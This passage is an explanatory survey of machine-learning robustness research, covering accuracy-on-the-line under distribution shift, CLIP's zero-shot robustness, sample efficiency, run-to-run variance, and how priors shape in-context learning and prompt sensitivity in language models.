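The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy should score 82% on the shifted data, and one with 95% should score 88%. The second term is the classifier's distance from the line. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given θ, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

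That argument holds only if θ is unrelated to Δ. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data may contain information about the shift, in which case a pretrained model can lie above the line. But the second term need not be positive, and a prior that favours the wrong features would put a model below the line.

### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, there is no clear linear relationship between a model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Miller and colleagues still found this variation after averaging each model over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the linear relationship,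 which then accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, the figure rose to 93%, as expected from the simplified model.

Models that are more accurate on the original data can even be less accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) produced the same effect in *Deconstructing Distributions* by collecting 1,000 test images on which stronger CIFAR-10 models tended to do worse. A gain of 20 points on CIFAR-10 came with a loss of nearly 20 points on these images.

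Ambiguity and wrong labels explain some but not all pictures of this kind. For example, one ImageNet photograph shows a Dalmatian with a football, and only the better models detect the ball, which draws them away from the official label. Kaplun and colleagues found far fewer such pictures for pretrained models than for models trained from scratch, even when the two had the same architecture and overall accuracy. Pretraining therefore made overall accuracy a better guide to how models perform on individual pictures.

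Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, and compared ordinary and shifted accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets. Shifted accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy on only some of the pairs. On others, models with almost the same ordinary accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, all the models failed on the shifted data, or the two accuracies had no clear relationship. They found no pair where shifted accuracy fell as ordinary accuracy rose, which suggests that this pattern appears only under unusual conditions or through deliberate selection.

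Of the measures Wenzel and colleagues took on data from the training distribution, accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task was an even better predictor.

Fitting a line requires labels for at least some of the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that wherever accuracy follows a line, so does the rate at which two networks agree, which can be measured without labels. Later methods also estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. In the tests in *ALSA* (2025), every existing method was off by more than 10% on at least one dataset, while the paper's new method stayed below 10% on all of them. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns that such forecasts can be spurious for tabular models trained on uncurated text embeddings (numerical representations of text).

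### CLIP and the cost of more training

Much of the hope that few-shot learners are more robust comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million images paired with text. CLIP can classify an image without any labelled examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing it with a written description of each category. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues tested it on seven natural variations of ImageNet, including sketches, video frames and objects seen from unusual angles. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these variations by up to 75%.

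The researchers then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's internal features, using the whole ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the one shifted set that closely reproduces ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 2.8 on sketches. The classifier's effective robustness was about the same as that of the best earlier ImageNet models.

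CLIP classifiers trained on 1 to 128 examples per category were more robust than standard models but less robust than zero-shot CLIP, and their advantage over standard models shrank as the number of examples grew. With 16 examples per category, CLIP matched its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust. CLIP's features stayed the same, so the classifier could still use what CLIP had learned in pretraining, but with more examples it relied more on patterns specific to ImageNet.

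This fits with the result on subsets of CIFAR-10. A model trained from scratch has no advantage from pretraining to lose, so the number of examples only moves it along the line. CLIP had such an advantage, and training on fewer examples preserved more of it. Radford and colleagues said they could not tell whether the effect was specific to CLIP, to ImageNet or to their way of training the classifier. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) later found that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost some of their robustness but kept a significant part of it.

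The advantage seems to depend on what the pretraining data contain. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. The advantage also depends on the type of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models except under natural shifts.

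Radford and colleagues found, for example, that zero-shot CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a basic statistical classifier trained on the raw pixels. When they searched the pretraining data, they found almost no similar images. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and instead relies on a dataset so varied that most test data will resemble something in it. To predict how a model will behave, an observer therefore needs to know what is in its pretraining data as well as how many task examples it has seen.

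### Three ways to need fewer examples

If CLIP's result were general, any change that lets a model learn from fewer examples should also make it more robust. Liu and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets across three language tasks: natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), sentiment analysis of reviews, and extractive question answering (finding the answer to a question in a passage).

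They raised sample efficiency in three ways. They phrased the task in ordinary language during fine-tuning, so that the model could reuse its pretrained ability to fill in missing words. They also used larger models, testing five sizes of BERT, and more pretraining text, testing versions of RoBERTa that had seen 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

A fair comparison requires models with the same ordinary accuracy, but two models rarely match exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each model on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results. The resulting curves show how many examples a model needs to reach a given ordinary accuracy, and its accuracy on shifted data at that point.

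All three changes improved sample efficiency, at least when examples were scarce. The table shows how effective robustness changed, averaged over the shifted datasets.

| Change to the model | Language inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task phrased in ordinary language | Higher, up to about 1,000 examples | Higher, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Almost unchanged | Higher | Almost unchanged |
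| More pretraining text | Higher | Higher | Almost unchanged |

The gains from phrasing faded steadily as the number of examples grew. Past the thresholds in the table, models fine-tuned this way had essentially the same sample efficiency and robustness as normally fine-tuned ones, which resembles the pattern for CLIP. But zero-shot language models, including a version of GPT-3, did not have the advantage that zero-shot CLIP had. They were no more robust than models fine-tuned with a few examples, and sometimes less.

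The effects also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Phrasing the task in ordinary language did not improve robustness when the model was trained on MNLI, a standard inference dataset, and tested on SNLI, another one. Pretraining on more text did not change average robustness in question answering, but it did improve robustness on biomedical questions.

In one case, the more sample-efficient models were less robust. Larger models trained on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, did better on other such sentences but no better on IMDb, which has paragraph-long reviews. At the same accuracy on SST-2, larger models were less accurate on IMDb than small ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, since larger models were no better at handling texts longer than their training examples. Someone who had compared the two datasets could have expected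 trouble with length, but someone relying on the averages for sentiment analysis would have expected the more sample-efficient models to be more robust.

One study of models from before 2023, tested on tasks with short, fixed answers, concludes that sample efficiency and robustness are separate goals, and that improving one often does not improve the other. The study does not cover in-context learning, where the wording of the prompt also matters.

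### Images with few labels

Singh and colleagues looked for the same relationship in image models, using ImageNet and the wildlife and tissue datasets described above. They trained the models on roughly 1,000 to 30,000 labelled images, which is a lot for few-shot learning but far less than usual for these datasets. For ImageNet, this meant 1, 5 or about 13 images per category.

The table compares CLIP with DINO, a model pretrained on ImageNet pictures without labels. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on ordinary data and then on shifted data, averaged over the three amounts of training data.

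| Model | ImageNet | Wildlife cameras | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labelled examples | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| CLIP, few labelled examples | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| DINO, few labelled examples | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

On ImageNet, CLIP did much worse with a few labelled examples than with none. The classifier trained on those examples had to learn each category from scratch, without using the category's name. Radford and colleagues noticed the same weakness when they compared CLIP with people. Seeing one picture of each of 37 cat and dog breeds raised people's accuracy from 54% to 76%, and almost all of the gain came from pictures they had been unsure about. People combined the example with what they already knew, which CLIP's few-shot classifier did not do well.

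On the other two datasets the order reversed, and DINO did better than CLIP even though it was trained on far fewer images. Zero-shot CLIP was close to chance on the tissue images. Nobody could have predicted this reversal from the ImageNet results. It makes more sense if CLIP's robustness comes from having seen similar images in training, since labelled tissue samples are presumably rare among captioned images on the internet.

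The wildlife photographs also show why effective robustness can mislead. Singh and colleagues calculated that zero-shot CLIP had an effective robustness of +8.5 points there, measured against the curve for standard models, but its shifted accuracy was 23.2 points below that of their reference model trained on all the data. CLIP was more accurate on the new cameras than on the familiar ones, but did badly on both. Effective robustness means less on the tissue images, because the curve fit the standard models poorly. It accounted for 50% of the variation between them, compared with 94% on ImageNet and 96% on the wildlife photographs.

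The researchers tried several methods known to improve robustness with full training sets. Most worked on ImageNet, but many failed on the other datasets when labels were scarce. The one exception was WiSE-FT, applied to CLIP, which keeps part of the original prior by averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. But on the tissue images, where the zero-shot model was near chance, the version that succeeded gave all the weight to the fine-tuned model.

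### Meta-learning against large-scale pretraining

The comparison so far leaves out learners that were trained on many small tasks. *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) compares them with Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large image models with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, on a combination of two existing benchmarks. Meta-Dataset, which is used in meta-learning research, consists of small tasks drawn from sources such as birds, fungi and traffic signs. VTAB has a wider range of tasks, including classifying medical images and judging distances, with 1,000 training examples each.

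BiT had the highest average scores. When all the models were trained only on ImageNet, it led by at least 3.5 points on Meta-Dataset and 10.4 on VTAB, and with 300 million pretraining images its lead was larger. But much of this lead came from BiT's size, which is hard to match with meta-learning. When the researchers shrank BiT to the size usual in meta-learning, the best meta-learners beat it on Meta-Dataset but still did clearly worse on VTAB, whose tasks were less like their training tasks. One of these meta-learners was trained on several datasets and did worse on VTAB than another trained only on ImageNet. This agrees with the experiments on divisors and alphabets, where a learned prior helped on tasks similar to the training tasks and was unreliable on less similar ones.

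Large-scale pretraining also had weaknesses. On Omniglot's handwritten characters and on QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches, BiT pretrained on 300 million images did worse than a much smaller meta-learner trained only on ImageNet. On traffic signs, more pretraining data made BiT less accurate.

Dumoulin and colleagues removed some of the extra data to find out what it contributed. Removing copies of test images made almost no difference, but removing all pictures of aircraft, birds and fungi, about 3% of the collection, clearly lowered accuracy on aircraft and birds. A model may therefore need few examples of a new kind of bird only because it has already seen many birds.

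### Whether retraining gives the same behaviour

A robustness score usually comes from one training run or the average of a few, and another run may give a different score. The best-known case is the 100 copies of BERT described earlier. On ordinary sentence pairs, any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. McCoy and colleagues found that the copies were also fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of unusual pairs. They varied most on the sixth, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first without following from it. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 5% to 55%.

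A shortcut that works on the training data fails on those pairs. A model can do well in training by assuming that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. Fewer than 0.1% of the training examples contradict this assumption, so the data barely distinguish it from a rule that uses grammar. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts later work which found that the copies fall into two groups, one that uses grammar to some extent and one that uses the shortcut. The groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of weights with low training error.

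McCoy and colleagues suggested that stronger inductive biases might reduce the variation. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) provides partial evidence. After one pass through the training data, the base version of BERT was right on 3.6% of the pairs where the shortcut fails, and the large version on 27.6%. After six passes, the figures were 43.5% and 68.0%. A large RoBERTa model reached 92.4%. Ordinary accuracy changed much less, rising from 83.8% to 84.5% for the base version of BERT.

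Bandel and colleagues trace the benefit of size to pretraining. Larger models were much better than smaller ones at predicting improbable sentences but only slightly better on probable ones, so they may learn more from the rare examples that contradict the shortcut. The improvement didn't extend to every task. The large RoBERTa model was right only 23.9% of the time on pairs of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The paper reports the median of six runs for each model, so its results show that a better prior can raise typical accuracy but not how much the runs differ.

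In one study that did measure the differences between runs, the larger model was less repeatable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for the base and large versions of BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test-set error rate was 0.80 points for the base version and 2.24 for the large one. Part of this variation arises because two equally good models can score differently on a particular set of test sentences. With that part removed, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the large version had about 100 times the variance.

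A larger model can therefore need fewer examples, as Liu and colleagues found for BERT, and still vary more between runs. They suspected such instability when the large version of BERT, trained on fewer than 1,000 reviews, was less robust than expected.

Training on few examples seems to make results vary more between runs, though not always. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models three times each on only 128 examples of language inference. The largest OLMo2 model's ordinary accuracy across runs was 87.4% ± 12.0 points when trained on MNLI and 81.8% ± 24.8 points when trained on SNLI. By contrast, all 100 copies of BERT trained on the full MNLI dataset had ordinary accuracies within 1.2 points of one another.

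When the same OLMo2 model learned from 128 examples of SNLI instead, its ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.1 points, but its accuracy on MNLI still varied by 5.1. A model can therefore give steady ordinary results after learning from few examples, but here the steadiness again did not carry over to shifted data. The comparison with BERT is loose because the models, training methods and number of runs differ. A small spread can also mislead, since several of the models scored close to 50% on the harder tests, which is chance, and models that are all guessing will have similar scores.

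Using a different architecture may not help either. Wenzel and colleagues found datasets where models had similar accuracy on ordinary data but very different accuracy on shifted data. In these cases, the models' ranking looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments above used models that are now several years old. Boglioni and colleagues went on to test something that matters for newer models as well, which is whether robustness to one shift predicts robustness to another. They tested each model at many points during fine-tuning, on ordinary data and on seven shifted datasets. For each shifted dataset, they estimated the accuracy expected from ordinary accuracy and subtracted it from the actual score:

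residual = actual shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy

This is effective robustness, measured along a single training run. They then calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of datasets. If a model were becoming more robust in general, its residuals on different datasets should rise and fall together. The residuals did so for some pairs but moved in opposite directions for others, and a pair that was positively correlated in one model could be negatively correlated in another. The pattern was no clearer with larger models or a different training set.

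After training on 128 examples from SNLI, one set of OPT models with 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on a test where both sentences share most of their words. OPT's accuracy on shifted data also swung unpredictably during training. The newer OLMo2 family did not have these swings.

Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on one shifted dataset helps predict accuracy on another. But they compared many separately trained image models, while Boglioni and colleagues compared stages in the training of a single language model. A second shifted test may therefore help in choosing between models but much less in deciding when to stop training. Boglioni and colleagues tested only language inference, and they could not establish whether the pretraining data included the test sets, in which case the tests would not have been new to the model.

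In at least one recent test of image classifiers, accuracy on shifted data still rose with ordinary accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measured how accuracy declines as an image disturbance grows stronger. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher ordinary accuracy explained the whole advantage. With ordinary accuracy controlled for, the correlation between model size and shifted accuracy was −0.36.

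Testing a model only on hard examples of a familiar kind can give a misleading idea of where it will fail on shifted ones. *OODBench* (2026) compared the failures of large vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on different sets of images. The patterns of failures on two sets of hard ordinary pictures had a correlation above 0.9, but the correlation between hard ordinary pictures and out-of-distribution ones was −0.65.

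Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell when a model is unreliable. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) used 56 image classifiers to test methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures. Detection improved with ordinary accuracy up to about 76% on ImageNet, then declined very slightly. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier found that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, carried over to shifted data worse than any other property they measured.

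*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes a model whose perplexity tracked its performance closely on ordinary data, with a correlation of −0.94 over training. On shifted data, the version with the best accuracy had some of the worst perplexity, because it had become more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

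## Language models given a few examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt rule out some ways of doing the task, and the language model's prior determines which of the remaining ways it uses. The examples don't change the prior itself.

### Examples that pick out a task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the examples in a prompt help a model infer which pretraining task the prompt calls for. In one of their illustrations, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". Short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that predicts such text well has learned this pattern. Two examples are enough to indicate the pattern, and GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish".

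In their mathematical model, every pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that determines how its words follow one another. The prediction averages over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

PFNs approximate a formula of the same form, but their designers chose the prior. Nobody wrote down a language model's concepts or their probabilities.

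A prompt is also unlike the text the model trained on, since no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These joins can mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the prediction becomes as accurate as it can be if, for the right concept θ* and every other concept θ,

Σ KL(θ*, θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side sums, over the tokens of one example, how much the two concepts' next-token predictions differ. The right side bounds the error that comes from unnatural starts and separators. Longer examples help because they increase the left side. The proof assumes that the model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly and that the correct concept was part of it.

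Xie and colleagues trained small networks on invented text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. A network trained on a single concept gained nothing from examples, and a network trained on all five failed when the prompts came from new concepts. This failure is weak evidence about a model trained on much of the internet, because five concepts are very few. The regression transformers of Raventós and colleagues handled new rules well only after training on thousands of rules.

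### Two sentences that fit two rules

Suppose a prompt labels "The soup was wonderful" as 1 and "The film was dreadful" as 0. The label 1 could mark either a positive mood or a mention of food. The model must then label "The film was wonderful", which is 1 under the mood rule and 0 under the food rule.

Bayes' rule gives

odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the labels under "mood" / probability under "food")

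Suppose that under either rule a sentence gets the expected label 90% of the time, because real text contains mistakes. Both examples fit both rules, so the ratio is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9) = 1 and the odds stay the same. If the mood rule was 19 times as likely beforehand, its probability is still 0.95, and the probability of label 1 for the third sentence is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

If the food rule was 19 times as likely, the answer is 0.14. A hundred more examples of the same kind wouldn't change either figure.

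The example "The soup was dreadful", labelled 1, would help separate the rules because it favours the food rule by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the prior odds are 19 to 1 for the mood rule, one such example reduces them to about 2 to 1, and a second puts the food rule ahead by about 4 to 1. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1, it would take four examples to put the food rule ahead. If the food rule has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples can put it ahead.

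The prior odds determine how a model answers an ambiguous prompt and how much contrary evidence would be needed to change that answer. Researchers can estimate these odds with ambiguous prompts.

### Measuring what a model favours

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 examples that fit two rules equally well, then tested which rule each model followed. Each prompt held 16 texts labelled only 0 or 1, and the rules disagreed on all 1,200 test texts. One version, davinci, had only been pretrained. The other, text-davinci-002, had also been instruction-tuned, which means it was trained to follow written requests.

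On film and restaurant reviews, both davinci and text-davinci-002 usually followed sentiment. When the rival rule was whether a review contained a particular word ("food" or "nice"), text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 97.8% of the time. On toxic comments, neither version had a clear preference. The versions differed on pairs of sentences, where the standard task is to judge whether one follows from the other. When the rival rule was the genre of the text, davinci followed the standard task only 11.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for text-davinci-002, so someone who had tested only one version would have mispredicted the other. Instruction tuning may not fully explain this difference, because the two versions also differ in their pretraining data.

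Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the rival rule. In one test they replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fit the rival rule but contradicted sentiment. In another they kept the ambiguous examples and added a written instruction to use the rival rule. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment.

| Rival rule | Ambiguous examples | Eight contrary examples | Written instruction |
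|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 92% | 1% | 1% |
| Has a word in capitals | 98% | 56% | 62% |
| Contains "food" or "nice" | 98% | 66% | 69% |
| Short or long | 99% | 76% | 81% |
| Ends in "!" or "." | 99% | 98% | 85% |

The five preferences look equally strong in the first column, but eight contrary examples almost eliminated one and barely affected another. An ambiguous prompt shows which rule a model favours but not how strongly. In the calculation above, eight contrary examples would overturn odds of 43 million to 1, so the punctuation rule either had almost no prior probability or was hard for the model to detect in the examples. Si and colleagues found that rules unrelated to meaning, such as length, were generally the hardest to impose.

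A harsher test contradicts the prior in every example. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per category and swapped a growing share of the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. They did not swap the test labels, so a model that fully followed the swapped examples would score 0%. As the share rose from none to all, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models' accuracy fell no further than about chance, so the examples could weaken their prior but not reverse it.

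Larger models were better at using the evidence in the prompt, even though they have presumably learned stronger associations from pretraining, which might have made them resist it more. They also did better when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which remove the help that label names normally give.

Instruction tuning helped models learn from meaningless labels but made them less likely to follow swapped ones. Accuracy was scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the swapped ones would score below chance. Google's untuned PaLM models went as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models never fell below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones. Even models that can follow swapped labels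 therefore tend to follow them less reliably than labels that agree with their prior.

These experiments measure a prior but don't show where it came from. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, controlled the source by adding facts about eight invented things to the pretraining text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Things in the same category shared properties, but the text never named the categories. When the models learned a new property of one thing, they extended it more strongly to the other member of its category than to more distant things. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. When a prompt implied different categories, the models followed those instead.

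In this experiment, larger models generalised less along the categories when models of all sizes were given the same data, apparently because the larger ones memorised the individual facts faster. Size therefore doesn't always have the same effect on how strongly a prior shapes predictions.

### Forecasting errors from common text

An observer who can't probe a model might still forecast its errors from what it was trained to do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, started from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

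P(input | output) × P(output)

Decoding a cipher has only one correct output, so how common that output is as a piece of text should not matter. But a network estimates imprecisely how well each possible output fits the coded letters, so how common the output is also affects the answer. Suppose the coded letters make "chanted" 20 times as likely as "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as common in that kind of sentence. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of "changed". GPT-4 made this mistake when it decoded a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", writing "changed" instead of "chanted".

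McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would make more mistakes when the right answer is improbable text and when the task is rare online, and that the probability of the input would matter less. They then tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
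| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

As forecast, GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much better when the shift was common online. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and someone who can decode one shift can decode them all. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with those shifts, but under 3% with any other. Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences or famous quotations, as one would expect if the prior outweighed the message, so someone who couldn't read the cipher would see no sign of a mistake. In an example from the preprint *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned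 from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

This is one of the clearest cases in which people could forecast a model's behavior without anyone having written down its prior. But the forecasts only rank cases by difficulty and don't give error rates. The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected models to do badly, and Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts.

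The pattern is weaker in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, but the gap between common and rare tasks had almost vanished. For example, o1 correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens on the second-letter task.

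The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was noticeably worse at sorting the list in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) found something similar in a newer model, GPT-5.4-Mini. The study changed databases so that they contradicted what models know from pretraining, then measured the drop in accuracy. The model had no drop on questions that required looking up a single fact, but it lost 10.1 and 18.9 percentage points on the two harder levels, which required combining tables or longer reasoning.

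Newer models have overcome earlier models' limits on simple lookups and some rare tasks, but the prior still affects their answers on harder tasks. This agrees with the original derivation, in which the probability of the output matters only where the model is unsure. To use the forecast today, an observer has to estimate both how common a task is online and how hard it is for the particular model.

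### Learning a new rule or choosing an old one

Xie and colleagues describe the model as choosing among tasks it already knows. Critics object that models can also learn new rules from a prompt. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests this by changing the rules of arithmetic. Under one altered rule, every result is 5 too high, so 123 + 10 = 138. The model sees worked examples and must answer a new question without being told the rule. The test uses nine kinds of alteration and generates fresh questions from a random seed, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

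With no examples and no statement of the rule, GPT-5 scored 19.8%, because the altered rule sometimes gives the usual answer. It scored 73.7% with eight examples and 87.7% with 512, slightly more than the 83.7% it reached from a written statement of the rule alone. Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, reached only 51.3% with 512 examples. Prompts can now hold far more examples than the 16 or so that Si and colleagues could fit.

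Models given few examples sometimes scored low because they chose a rule that fit the examples but was not the intended one. O'Brien and colleagues turned each model's explanation into a short program and checked whether it reproduced all the examples and the model's answer. With one example, counting these alternative rules as correct raised GPT-5's score by 59 points, since a single example fits many rules, as in the soup and film case. With 16 or more examples, the change made almost no difference.

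The most informative comparison separated learning a new rule from overriding an old one. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" might mean multiplication. The other replaced the operators with arbitrary letters, as in "5 A 4". With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 28.8% on swapped operators and 96.4% on letters. With 512 examples, it scored 44.5% and 99.6%. The model learned the new symbols easily and had trouble only when the examples conflicted with what it already knew.

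This is good evidence that models can learn a mapping that was absent from their pretraining text. But it doesn't refute the selection account, because the letters still stood for ordinary operations, and pretraining text contains many definitions that assign meanings to symbols. Xie and colleagues themselves suggested that a model might handle an unseen concept by recombining familiar parts.

The results with "foo" and "bar" are also evidence of learning, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes transformers that generalised to types of function absent from their pretraining. But Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which random labels in the examples barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that those models recognised the task and ignored the labels. Si and colleagues found that suggestive label names sometimes influenced a model more than examples that contradicted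 them.

Another objection is that in-context learning isn't Bayesian at all. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner that gives a label a 70% probability now must expect its later forecasts for that label to average 70%. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate this condition, called the martingale property, and tests on each task whether a model's predictions are Bayesian. The odds calculation is therefore best treated as an approximation.

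For forecasting, the type of error matters more than this dispute. When Qwen2.5 72B had few examples, many of its wrong answers were correct in ordinary arithmetic, so they were predictable. With more examples, it gave fewer of these answers and more that were wrong under both ordinary arithmetic and the altered rule. Extra examples therefore raised its accuracy but made more of the remaining mistakes hard to predict. Under some altered rules, such as reversing the digits of every number, it still often used ordinary arithmetic after 512 examples.

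### Reordering and rewording the prompt

In-context learning involves no retraining, so the closest test of repeatability is to change the examples, their order or the wording around them. The order of the examples can't affect the soup and film calculation, because the factors have the same product in any order, but it can affect predictions in Xie and colleagues' model, because the network treats the prompt as one continuous document. When they tested a small transformer on the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, its accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points.

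Early language models' performance varied widely with the prompt. Reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a higher average score than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts.

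The effect of example order now looks much smaller on standard tests. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. When they reordered a set, accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 points when they swapped in different examples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would be about 6 points apart.

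Newer models weren't always less sensitive to the order of the examples in the prompt. GPT-5-nano's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points when the examples were reordered, higher than that of 11 of the 14 other models. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so a developer can't rely on one good order everywhere.

In the altered-arithmetic tests with eight examples, GPT-5's average score varied by 0.4 points across four wordings of the instructions, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B's varied by 13.5. GPT-5's average score therefore barely depended on the wording, even on tasks that contradicted its prior.

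Researchers disagree about how much sensitivity to wording remains. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of it to rigid scoring that marks a correct answer wrong because it uses different words. When a language model judged the answers instead, the scores of seven models varied much less across 12 prompt templates. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving changes to the input can still lower average performance by up to about 21%, and that leading and smaller models are similarly sensitive. Both papers can be right, since better scoring removes only the variation caused by scoring errors.

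Position can have a very large effect in some designs. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) varied the order of the items a model had to process, not the order of worked examples, by moving the items with the most common label. Every tested model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst arrangements, and for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick the gap was about 90. The models generally did best when the majority items came first, and often did worse than chance when those items were in the middle. Someone who knows this pattern can forecast which arrangements are likely to fail.

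## Language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples

Unlike examples in a prompt, fine-tuning changes the weights that encode a model's prior. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about one subject, or even a few hundred, can change how the model behaves on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

### Insecure code and its control

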